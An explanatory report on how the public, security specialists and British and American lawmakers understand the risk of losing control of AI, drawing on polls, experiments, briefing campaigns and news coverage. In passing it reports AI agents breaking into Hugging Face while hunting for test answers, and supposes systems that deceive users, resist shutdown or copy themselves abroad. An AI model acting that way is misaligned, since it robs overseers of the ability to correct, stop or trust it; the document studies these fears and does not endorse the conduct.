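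In the Politico poll, most Trump voters (60 per cent) and most Kamala Harris voters (70 per cent) saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The 17 per cent who chose "almost certain" were spread evenly between the two groups.

Age differences depend on the question. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that younger people were more likely to think AI could cause extinction, but the oldest were most in favour of a pause. In Annenberg Public Policy Center figures for February and March 2026, 53 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 gave a negative answer about AI's impact, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Yet in YouGov's poll that spring, adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think AI was moving at the right pace (28 per cent compared with 18 per cent). In October, AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60.

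Young people may be thinking more about jobs than about an AI takeover. Gallup (2026) found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in one year.

Knowledge and experience have no simple effect on concern either. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of everyone. But people who had worked in the technology industry were about as likely as the public as a whole to fear that a technology would end the human race (43 per cent against 41).

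Comparisons between countries are hard to make because pollsters ask different questions, and a ranking of the United States, Britain and Germany by fear would mostly reflect those differences. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence ending all human life* (2026) asked in September whether this was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". The question is about plausibility, so a calm person and a terrified one could give the same answer. In the same month, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings, so the change was not confined to the United States. The German public in Brauner and colleagues' study leaned towards expecting a loss of control, but the study used a scale that can't be converted into either the British or the American answers.

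### A survey that would show how deep the concern runs

A more informative survey would ask the same randomly recruited people several kinds of question, in an order that keeps the early questions from influencing the later ones. Better wording of a single question won't settle how many people worry.

The survey would first ask people to say in their own words what worries them about the next twenty years, without mentioning AI, and then what worries them about AI. It would then describe two dangers separately, people misusing AI and AI systems acting in ways that nobody can stop, and ask how worried respondents are about each. Respondents would also estimate the chance of each as a number, such as one in a hundred, for the next ten years and the next fifty. A random half would get Quinnipiac's wording and the other half YouGov's, to measure how much of the gap between 73 and 43 per cent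 comes from the wording.

The survey would then test how much concern about AI matters when people must weigh it against other issues. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choices. The options could be candidates for Congress who differ on AI safety, health care, taxes and immigration. If a voter is "very concerned" but a candidate's position on AI never changes her choice, her opinion is real but has no political effect.

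Finally, the researchers would interview the same people again after three months, and again after the next major incident. Rethink Priorities worried that some answers on such an unfamiliar topic are "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because a pollster asked. Such answers should change considerably between interviews even if nothing happens in the meantime. About 1,600 people in each wave would be enough to detect most real shifts of 5 points in the overall population, and fewer would be enough if the same people answered each time. Comparing parties or age groups would take more.

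If most of the 73 per cent never mention loss of control unprompted, and give a different answer three months later, campaigners can't expect their support to last once people face a ban's drawbacks. If their answers are stable, they distinguish escaped agents from misuse, and they will give up a candidate they otherwise prefer, then AI's low ranking in June had more to do with rent, health care and a feeling of powerlessness than with indifference.

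## What people picture when they think of AI escaping control

People can have a sincere, stable worry about AI that is strong enough to change their vote, but still be worried about a different scenario from the one researchers describe. Ruth, the imagined nurse, thought AI might wake up and decide it hated people. If most worried people share her mental model (a person's working picture of what something is and how it behaves), an official who cites their concern as support for containing AI agents is counting people who want protection from a different threat.

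### Tools, brains and the occasional god

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like…". They recruited about 1,000 people a month, for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They told participants that accuracy didn't matter. After discarding answers that resembled ChatGPT's, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group those with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 clusters, which covered about 90 per cent of the answers.

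| Kind of thing | Clusters, with their share of all metaphors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and machines | Tool 10%, search engine 9%, computer 7%, library 5%, mirror 4% | 35% |
| Minds and people | Brain 10%, assistant 8%, child 4%, synthesizer (such as a chef or painter) 3%, teacher 3%, friend 2%, thief 0.5% | 31% |
| Robots | Robot 8% | 8% |
| Forces and places | Future shaper 5%, unexplored realm 2% | 7% |
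| Supernatural beings | Genie 4%, god 1%, folklore character 1% | 6% |
| Other living things | Animal 2%, lifeform (such as a plant) 2% | 4% |

About a third of the participants compared AI to an object with no aims of its own, and it is hard to imagine an object like a calculator escaping human control. Even the robot cluster, which includes the Terminator, also includes a machine that "processes information but has no feelings". One participant made a rarer comparison, likening AI to teaching a dog tricks by rewarding good behaviour. This comes closest to how developers build AI. Trainers choose the rewards but can't choose exactly what the dog learns, and misalignment in AI can arise in the same way. Another participant in the same cluster called AI a tame wolf, "really cool but has potential to be dangerous".

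These metaphors are weak evidence about people's fears, because people were asked how AI works, not what could go wrong. Someone can compare today's chatbots to a calculator and still fear future ones. The last answers also date from August 2024, well before AI agents were breaking into companies.

Over the course of the study, people increasingly pictured AI as human-like, and usually as friendly. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent and their average warmth by 41 per cent, while the competence they implied fell by 8 per cent. "Friend", "teacher" and "god" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common.

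The best predictor of whether people trusted AI was how much they used it, followed by how warm and competent their metaphors for it were. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. The god result should interest campaigners who warn that AI could become far more powerful than any human, because people who already saw it that way tended to trust it more. But there were only 141 of them, and Cheng and colleagues can't say whether the metaphor affects trust or the other way round. Everything they measured, including age and AI use, explained only 21 per cent of the variation in trust. They adapted their trust questions from research on AI-generated content, so "trust" here may mean believing what AI writes rather than expecting it to stay under control.

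### Whether people fear a will or feelings

Stories about dangerous AI often give the machine both independence and feelings, so people's reactions to them can't show which of the two is frightening. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and looks things up. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on and had dropped its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came in. One experiment varied only autonomy, one varied only sentience, and two varied both. Participants then rated, among other things, how much AI in general might harm people, including future generations.

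Describing an AI as autonomous made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy. Describing it as sentient did so in only one of three, where participants were told nothing about autonomy. Those participants seem to have inferred autonomy from feelings, since people who read that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who read that it had none. When the description also specified whether Corion could act independently, whether it had feelings made no clear difference to how harmful AI seemed.

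The effects were small. In the first experiment, autonomy added about half a point on a seven-point scale, and in the last and largest, it explained about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Autonomy also did not raise support for banning advanced AI, but the proposed bans included one on AI-enhanced humans and one on sentient AI, neither of which would do much about an assistant that changes its own goals.

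These results are mildly encouraging about public understanding, because the expert argument also depends on how capably a system pursues a goal, not on whether it has feelings. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but it moves it out of danger because keeping it makes a win more likely. An AI agent might evade shutdown for the same kind of reason. Consciousness wouldn't make this more likely, and a conscious system with good aims could be safe.

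People who think the danger depends on whether AI has feelings may mistakenly dismiss the scenario because they believe machines can't feel, or panic needlessly when a chatbot writes that it is lonely. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 19 per cent of Americans in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey thought some AI was already sentient.

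Part of the confusion may come from how people use the word "sentient", though. In a pilot study by Pauketat and colleagues, people counted free will as part of sentience, along with emotions and self-awareness. So a person who fears that AI will "become sentient" may mean that it will have a will of its own, which is much closer to what researchers worry about.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human-like language, such as "the model thinks", gives the public false ideas about AI, as critics often claim. The study gave 718 people neutral articles about AI, some in human-like language and some with that language edited out. The wording made little or no difference to whether readers thought people might lose control of AI. The wording of one article doesn't seem to change how people picture AI, but a study of a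 single reading session can't rule out a slow effect over years of headlines.

### What "control" means in people's own words

People who complain about a lack of control may mean control over the machine, the company that made it, or their own lives. Civiqs, whose poll found that most Americans don't trust AI to be safe, asked respondents to write down how it was unsafe. With help from AI, Civiqs sorted 4,565 answers by each person's strongest concern. "Lack of control and regulation" accounted for 12 per cent, and the answers Civiqs quotes are mostly about companies chasing profit and nobody checking their work. "Who is monitoring the experts who are putting in the coding for the software?" one person asked. A separate category, for machines that disobey, accounted for 8 per cent. Some people in that group cited the Terminator, while one wrote that AI might in 10 to 15 years "work outside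 the parameters of its makers". Another 11 per cent worried most about people depending on AI and no longer thinking for themselves.

A single answer can also mix these meanings. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 US adults, 57 per cent rated AI's risks to society as high. The report's chapter *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* shows that 17 per cent of that group, or about one in ten of all adults, gave people's ability to control AI as their main reason. One man in his sixties wrote, "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." He was complaining as much about slow lawmaking as about the technology itself, which he expected to advance faster than people could anticipate.

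In April 2026 YouGov had an AI program interview 1,184 Americans about what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Twenty per cent raised long-term existential risk and 19 per cent raised governance. The existential theme combined AI escaping control with the misuse of AI as a weapon. Other people wanted more personal control over AI. One man asked for "more control over how my data is used" and wanted to choose when an AI should act and when it should only make suggestions.

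The people YouGov interviewed had all opted in to a conversation with an AI, and the company says they don't represent the country. People who want nothing to do with AI probably didn't opt in. The interviews are useful for showing the range of things people mean, but the percentages are weak evidence of how common each meaning is.

Chatbot users' online posts cover a similar range. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) places both one user's terror of superhuman systems and another's question about whether "embarrassing chats ever disappear" under the heading of autonomy and control.

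Many people worry about dependence on AI when a survey lists it as a possible harm. Anthropic showed Americans 20 possible harms from AI, and 56 per cent were worried about becoming unable to think for themselves, second only to job loss at 64 per cent. Someone with this worry could be describing an early stage of the gradual loss of control in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario without having heard the term. But most of the answers to Civiqs were about laziness and lost skills, not about firms and governments that no longer need people.

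Distrust of companies may also explain an apparent contradiction in the AIMS survey. Anthis and colleagues found that 48 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet 57 per cent thought humanity could control powerful AI. Someone can consistently hold both views by believing that control is possible but that the people in charge won't achieve it. *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a summary of the survey, reports that only 27 per cent trusted an AI's creators to keep control of its current and future versions.

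A politician who promises to "keep AI under human control" could appeal to people who want quite different laws. Containment tests and a reliable off switch would address the fear of disobedient machines. Someone angry at AI companies might prefer outside audits and liability, and someone who feels controlled by software might want the right to refuse an automated decision or delete their data. Audits could also help with disobedient machines, but a right to delete data would not.

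### Three beliefs that are partly right

People can reject the scenario without misunderstanding it. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 342 people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction to explain why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36 per cent said other problems mattered more and 22 per cent said AI wasn't a threat yet. Only 9 per cent, or about 30 people, argued that AI would remain under human control, and 5 per cent that it was incapable of such harm, often because it had no feelings. A campaign that corrected every factual mistake would leave most of these objections in place, though the sample was small and unweighted, and people don't always know their own reasons.

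The belief that someone can always unplug an AI is a reasonable first thought. AI runs on physical computers that somebody owns, and people regained control in every known incident of 2026. But they have to notice the problem first, which took OpenAI two months. If a system had copied itself to computers in several countries, people would have to shut it down in all of them. Switching it off may also do too much harm if hospitals and power networks come to rely on it. Many AI experts believe that AI can always be unplugged, and Field groups this belief with the view that future AI will be a tool without goals or drives of its own. The two fit together because such a tool would have no reason to stop anyone from unplugging it.

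Sceptics and frightened people like Ruth often wrongly assume that an AI would have to hate people to act against them. One sceptic told Rethink Priorities that a takeover was unlikely because AIs "don't experience actual emotion". A system does need some reason to act against people, and Thorstad's critique shows how much has to go wrong before a system would attempt a takeover, but the reason doesn't have to be an emotion. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were largely looking for answers to a test, and nobody has suggested that they acted out of dislike for the company.

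People who say "it was programmed to do that" are right, as Khlaaf is, to hold the company responsible, since its engineers choose the training data, the rewards and the permissions. But the phrase is wrong about how the behaviour arises, because a model can learn something nobody wrote into it, like the game-playing agent that ignored the coin. One respondent argued that companies "clearly can control exactly what it does" because they filter out illegal and sexual content. Filters show that developers can influence a model, but not that they can predict everything it will do.

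### A test that would show who understands

None of this shows how many worried people understand the scenario. A good test would have to measure understanding separately from agreement, since a sceptic can know the argument perfectly well and reject it. The questions should therefore ask what people who warn about loss of control claim, and not whether they are right. Respondents could mark statements like these as true or false:

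1. An AI system would have to become conscious first. (False)
2. It could happen with a system whose goal sounds harmless. (True)
3. A criminal who uses AI to empty bank accounts is an example. (False)
4. It could happen even if each AI system does what its owner asks. (True, in the gradual version)

Someone guessing would get half of these right on average, so researchers would need to add more items and ask respondents to explain the scenario in a few sentences. They could then compare how worried the high and low scorers are.

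Nobody appears to have published such a test for the general public, though Hou and colleagues came close. They gave 100 people articles about the dangers of AI, then nine multiple-choice questions to screen out anyone who hadn't done the reading. One question asked what "goal drift" means (an AI's objectives gradually moving away from their original purpose). Ninety-seven people got at least seven questions right, but they had finished reading only minutes earlier, so the result suggests that ordinary readers can follow the material, not that most people already know it.

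Other surveys leave out what people picture. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes public understanding of the subject as "an emerging area of study", but its survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk covered how large people thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. In 2023, Rethink Priorities called for surveys of how common the misconceptions are and experiments on whether correcting them changes people's minds.

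If high scorers worried as much as low scorers, officials could no longer dismiss the public's concern as a misunderstanding. If the worry came mostly from people who think a machine must become conscious before it can escape control, an AI company could calm much of the public without making anyone safer, by persuading people that its systems feel nothing.

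## What lawmakers and officials understand

Officials need to understand more than voters do, because they have to choose a remedy. A minister who thinks an AI system must hate people before it can escape control will look for the wrong warning signs. There is far less evidence about what officials believe than about what the public believes. The fullest recent source is a survey of American national security specialists, most of whom have worked in government but not in Congress.

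### How American security specialists rate the risk

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council.

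| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI match human knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | Median 2032; 80% expect it by 2035 |
| When will AI significantly surpass people in all domains (superintelligence)? | Median 2038; 20 respondents said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said 10% or more; most gave a lower figure |
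| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said below 1% |
| What chance of catastrophe is too high a price for leadership in AI? | 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, 26% at 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The typical respondent gave AI a one-in-three chance of operating outside human control within ten years, but a much smaller chance of killing 10 million people by 2050, even though the second question covers a longer period. Most respondents seem to have pictured a loss of control that people survive and perhaps reverse. That would be bounded rather than strict loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. Others may have pictured something worse, which could help explain why the answers ranged so widely.

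IST also highlighted its finding that 61 per cent put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest risk they would accept. But only 56 people gave definite answers about both the risk they expected and the risk they would accept, so the 61 per cent is about 34 people, less than a third of the sample. The 61 per cent also includes the 16 per cent who chose the same range for both answers, whose estimates might be slightly below their limit. Of the 56, 45 per cent clearly expected more risk than they would accept.

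The comparison was about catastrophe, which misuse could also cause, but according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili described it at the launch as a finding about humans losing control. Tkeshelashvili also called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which a median of 33 per cent doesn't support.

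The sample probably leans towards people who already take AI risk seriously. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence banned, supported the project. Even so, the respondents' views did not all match the institute's. When they ranked the top three AI threats to US national security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries and 39 per cent included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. A vocal minority rejected the idea of superintelligence as a guide to policy, and some of them thought companies used the idea to attract investment.

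The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili says the summer's incidents would surely have influenced the results. One question covered a similar scenario. IST asked 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, whether operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its assigned limits in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28 per cent were somewhat confident, and 48 per cent said it depended entirely on how people had built and set up the system.

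### What British parliamentarians had not heard

No survey of comparable depth covers British parliamentarians, but García Martínez of ControlAI held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with only their staff. About 42 per cent of the sample were MPs, 35 per cent were members of the House of Lords, and 22 per cent sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

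Most lawmakers knew little about AI of any kind. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez estimated after the first 70 or so briefings that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with it, usually because they had tried a chatbot for a simple task such as drafting a speech. It is hard to fear a takeover by AI that seems incapable, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

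She writes that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down. Whether lawmakers know this affects what they think the law should do. If an engineer had written the deception into the software, an inspector could find the code and the company could delete it. Since nobody wrote it, a regulator has to test how the system behaves.

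Some parliamentarians shared the public's assumption that a scheming machine must be conscious or evil. Another was mistaken about companies, telling García Martínez that the board would stop a system that posed unacceptable risks because "that is what boards are for!" Someone who believes this can accept every technical claim in the briefing and still see no need for a law.

At one hearing, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights introduced the subject with Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and supersede humans, before questioning Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety. Hawking described a sudden takeover, and lawmakers who know only that version may not recognise a gradual handover of decisions to machines as the same kind of danger.

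Americans who brief Congress tell similar stories. García Martínez quotes an advocate who met a member of the House of Representatives in February 2025 and found that the member didn't know that a language model's inner workings are hard to interpret. Two months later, the director of a district office asked the advocate for material explaining what a data centre is.

All of this evidence comes from campaigners, who have an interest in showing that lawmakers need briefing. García Martínez didn't test anyone's knowledge before or after a meeting. But her impression fits an earlier poll that ControlAI had no part in. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov carried out for a network of AI policy professionals, found that only 23 per cent of MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society.

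### How many signed after a briefing

By May 2025, one in three lawmakers who had met García Martínez had signed ControlAI's statement, which mentions extinction and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. She later reported more than 100 supporters, but not the share of briefed lawmakers who had signed. In a later comparison of the campaign with eight others in Britain, lgonza and a co-author estimated that share at about 48.5 per cent.

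The paper's two authors are not independent of ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of their data and had a chance to comment on the draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

The 48.5 per cent figure excludes politicians who signed without a meeting or before it started, so it is a better measure than dividing the 125 signatories in May 2026 by the 160 or so meetings. But it covers only people who agreed to meet an organisation that warns of extinction. Parliamentarians who ignored the invitation were probably less interested in the subject, so the same rate should not be assumed for them. The rise from one in three to about one in two may also reflect who attended, since more of those briefed may have been sympathetic already once supporters began introducing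 ControlAI to their colleagues. The growing list of names could also have reassured doubters.

lgonza and the co-author conclude that the campaign was among the fastest in their comparison. It gained 125 supporters in 16 months with about three staff working on Parliament, whereas Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, took five and a half years to gain 246. The ranking depends on whom one counts, though. Only 93 of ControlAI's supporters sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, which makes about 46 MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. It had advantages that ControlAI lacked, including Boris Johnson's early support and a public that already favoured a referendum.

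ControlAI's record in the United States is harder to interpret. The group says it has briefed "over 100" members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Most of these must have been staff, because lgonza and the co-author count only 18 members, and staff at more than 90 congressional offices. Briefing an aide can be very useful, but it is different from briefing a legislator in person.

### What a signature shows

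García Martínez treats a signature as a sign that a parliamentarian understands the issue. It does show more than politeness, which she says visitors to Parliament can expect whatever their hosts think of them. But signing the statement requires very little knowledge. A person can confirm that eminent people have warned of extinction without knowing their reasons, and the statement doesn't explain how superintelligence would threaten national security.

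She says her method also relies on authority. If she told parliamentarians that AI could cause extinction, they would ask how, and she doubts she has the standing to convince them on her own. She therefore shows them the list of people who signed the 2023 statement and gives them time to read the names before she explains anything. She then teaches them a few memorable phrases, such as "AI is grown, not built", because a politician who signs will have to defend the decision in public. A parliamentarian who can repeat that phrase has learned something true and important about AI, but may not be able to explain why a grown system would resist correction.

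Lawmakers have to rely on experts. They vote on medicines without knowing pharmacology, and trusting qualified people is usually sensible. But qualified people disagree about loss of control, so lawmakers need to know enough to question them and to notice when a proposed law doesn't match the danger. Neither signing nor refusing to sign proves that a parliamentarian does or doesn't understand the scenario, since one who refuses may understand it well and think it improbable, or believe it and dislike the remedy.

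Lawmakers' support also depends on how much they are asked to back. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister in a letter in September 2026 to back a ban, compared with the 93 at Westminster who had signed the softer statement by May. Some of the statement's supporters may have missed the letter, but others probably accept that AI is dangerous and don't want to prohibit superintelligence.

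ControlAI could measure how much its briefings teach by asking parliamentarians a few true-or-false questions about what the scenario involves, like those suggested for the public, before a briefing and again three months later. If those who signed did no better than those who declined, the campaign would be gaining support faster than it was improving understanding.

### Polls of elected officials

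Polls of elected officials tend to be small, old or on other subjects, because legislators' offices screen their calls. The largest poll on AI covered local politicians in the United States. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, with the largest rise among Republicans, from 43 to 68 per cent. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

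Among these officials, 52 per cent said they would feel inadequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, while 30 per cent said they would feel adequately informed. Most thought they were unlikely to face such decisions within a few years. Most expected familiar dangers such as surveillance (83 per cent) and misinformation (69 per cent), so the rise in support for regulation is little evidence of concern about loss of control.

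An anonymous poll of Ohio's state legislature in March 2026 drew 40 replies. Most respondents used AI in their legislative work, but confusion persisted about how to regulate it and who should, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Using a chatbot to summarise a bill teaches a legislator something about AI's abilities and mistakes, but almost nothing about whether an agent would evade its overseers. A broader study by Purdue University researcher Schiff used a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, but it examined how AI policy becomes a partisan issue.

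None of these polls covered the US Congress or the European Parliament, where a law on superintelligence would have the widest reach. Observers have to judge what those legislators understand from their public statements and actions, and this evidence overrepresents the few who focus on AI.

### Who has time to explain AI to a lawmaker

According to García Martínez, a British MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. These offices have to keep up with housing, hospitals, defence and any other subject that comes to a vote. Staff often told her they would like to learn more about AI but lacked the time.

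People who can explain the subject quickly have an advantage. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes how researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative prepared for Parliament's Evidence Week in 2026. They spent months on messages about Britain's access to advanced AI that they could deliver in under five minutes. That is enough time to say that people might lose control of AI, but hardly enough to explain each step of the scenario and the objections to it. ControlAI's briefings, by comparison, last about 45 minutes.

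Companies can send more people to lobby than campaign groups can. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. ControlAI had about one documented ministerial meeting in that period, though it concentrates on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. In the United States, García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. They also worked on tax, competition and many other issues, so the count overstates how much they lobbied on AI.

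Lawmakers often depend on AI companies for facts that nobody else has. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic hadn't released its model to the public, so an ordinary outside expert couldn't have checked the company's account. After the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Judging by these questions, a legislator can examine an incident in detail, but most of the answers had to come from OpenAI itself.

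Many of IST's respondents considered this dependence one of the government's most serious weaknesses. They said the government has too few technical experts and no independent means of testing AI systems, which makes it hard for officials to separate promotion from fact. Britain is better off in this respect because its AI Security Institute tests models itself.

Campaigners benefit from the same shortage of time and expertise. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that ControlAI drafted the bill to ban superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Outside groups often draft bills for backbenchers, and Sobel may know this one thoroughly. But a parliamentarian whose only long conversation about AI was with ControlAI relies as much on one source as a minister who hears mainly from Google. Either would learn more by also hearing from a critic such as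 Thorstad or Khlaaf.

### "Loss of control" in official language

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided no matter what. A year later, his old department received a parliamentary question about how it defined AI loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition.

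Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied on 5 March 2026 that models could behave in unintended ways, that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously, and that the AI Security Institute was studying it. He also mentioned a fund of up to £27 million for research into making AI systems follow people's goals. He gave no definition and didn't say whether departments shared one. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, gives his full answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The site also shows that he began his reply to a companion question, about how the government coordinates its preparations for such an event, with the same text.

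The answer leaves Parliament unable to tell what the government is preparing for. It doesn't prove that officials lack a definition, because ministers often avoid definitions that might later bind them. The government has been similarly careful about dates. In February 2026 Baroness Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, asked when ministers expected superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Leong replied for the government that there was considerable debate and that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030.

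Rules that use the phrase "loss of control" differ in what they cover. The European Union's Code of Practice describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. California's Senate Bill 53 makes loss of control a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would fall outside that part of the Californian law. But for a time OpenAI wasn't directing its agents, which comes close to the European description. Two officials could therefore agree on the facts of the incident and still disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

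Apollo Research warns that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what "loss of control" means in practice. IST's respondents saw no threshold or process in the United States for turning a warning sign into a decision. Officials would have to agree on a definition before they could set such a threshold.

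## Who spreads the warnings and how they travel

Most voters and officials have never seen an AI system evade its overseers. They hear about loss of control from films, newspapers, AI company employees, campaign groups and online video creators. The people who spread these warnings have different motives, and their audiences range from a few thousand to many millions.

### Fiction

Some people still name the first *Terminator* film, released in 1984, when pollsters ask how AI is unsafe. Film-makers want to entertain, and a villain with a grudge is easier to film than a system pursuing the wrong goal. That may be why people like Ruth, the imagined nurse, expect a dangerous machine to hate them.

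Researchers borrow these images too. Fast and Horvitz (2017) gave two film examples when they defined the fear of losing control in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*: Skynet, the military network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and *Ex Machina*, in which a robot manipulates a man into helping her escape.

Films make the scenario easy to picture and easy to laugh at. When the head of MI5 raised the subject, he distanced himself from Hollywood's version of it. The claim that Hollywood created the fear is a guess, because nobody appears to have measured how many people first met the idea in fiction or whether that made them more or less worried.

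### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Fast and Horvitz studied how the *New York Times* wrote about AI between 1986 and mid-2016. They searched more than 3 million articles, extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three online workers to mark the hopes and fears in each. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as large in the last years of the study as in the 1980s. AI coverage also grew sharply after 2009, so the number of articles expressing this fear must have grown even faster in those years.

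This trend rests on only 231 mentions of losing control that the workers found in thirty years of coverage, fewer than eight a year. A paragraph counted if just one of the three workers who read it saw the fear in it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another worry, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. A regular reader of the *Times* would have met the scenario now and then, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period.

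Some of the worry came from AI researchers themselves. In 2009 the newspaper reported that a group of computer scientists, at a meeting Horvitz had helped to organise, was debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a much broader study of news coverage in the years around the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o to list the harms each one mentioned. They found 16,312 articles from 27 countries that mentioned at least one harm.

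| Kind of risk | Share of the articles that mention it |
|---|---|
| Societal (such as lost jobs and political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance on AI) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as abusive images) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential share comes to about 1,200 articles, so fewer than 3 per cent of the nearly 43,000 AI articles the researchers could read mentioned an existential risk. The existential share was somewhat higher in right-leaning outlets than in left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent against 6.8). At the time, Republicans were also slightly more worried about extinction than Democrats.

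These figures probably undercount gradual loss of control. One article warned that AI might create financial mechanisms too complicated for any human to understand, so that people lost control of the financial system. Allaham and colleagues give this as an example of a societal risk, and they classify relying on AI's judgment over one's own as a cognitive risk. GPT-4o also put about 15 per cent of the harms in a test sample into a plainly wrong category. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge their readers may be under-represented.

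*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that leading American newspapers were cautious about AI, although some critics accuse journalists of hyping it. The study covered 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. More than half described AI's shortcomings, only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared except when somebody was criticising it. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71 per cent stressed benefits, compared with 12 per cent of those that quoted no such people.

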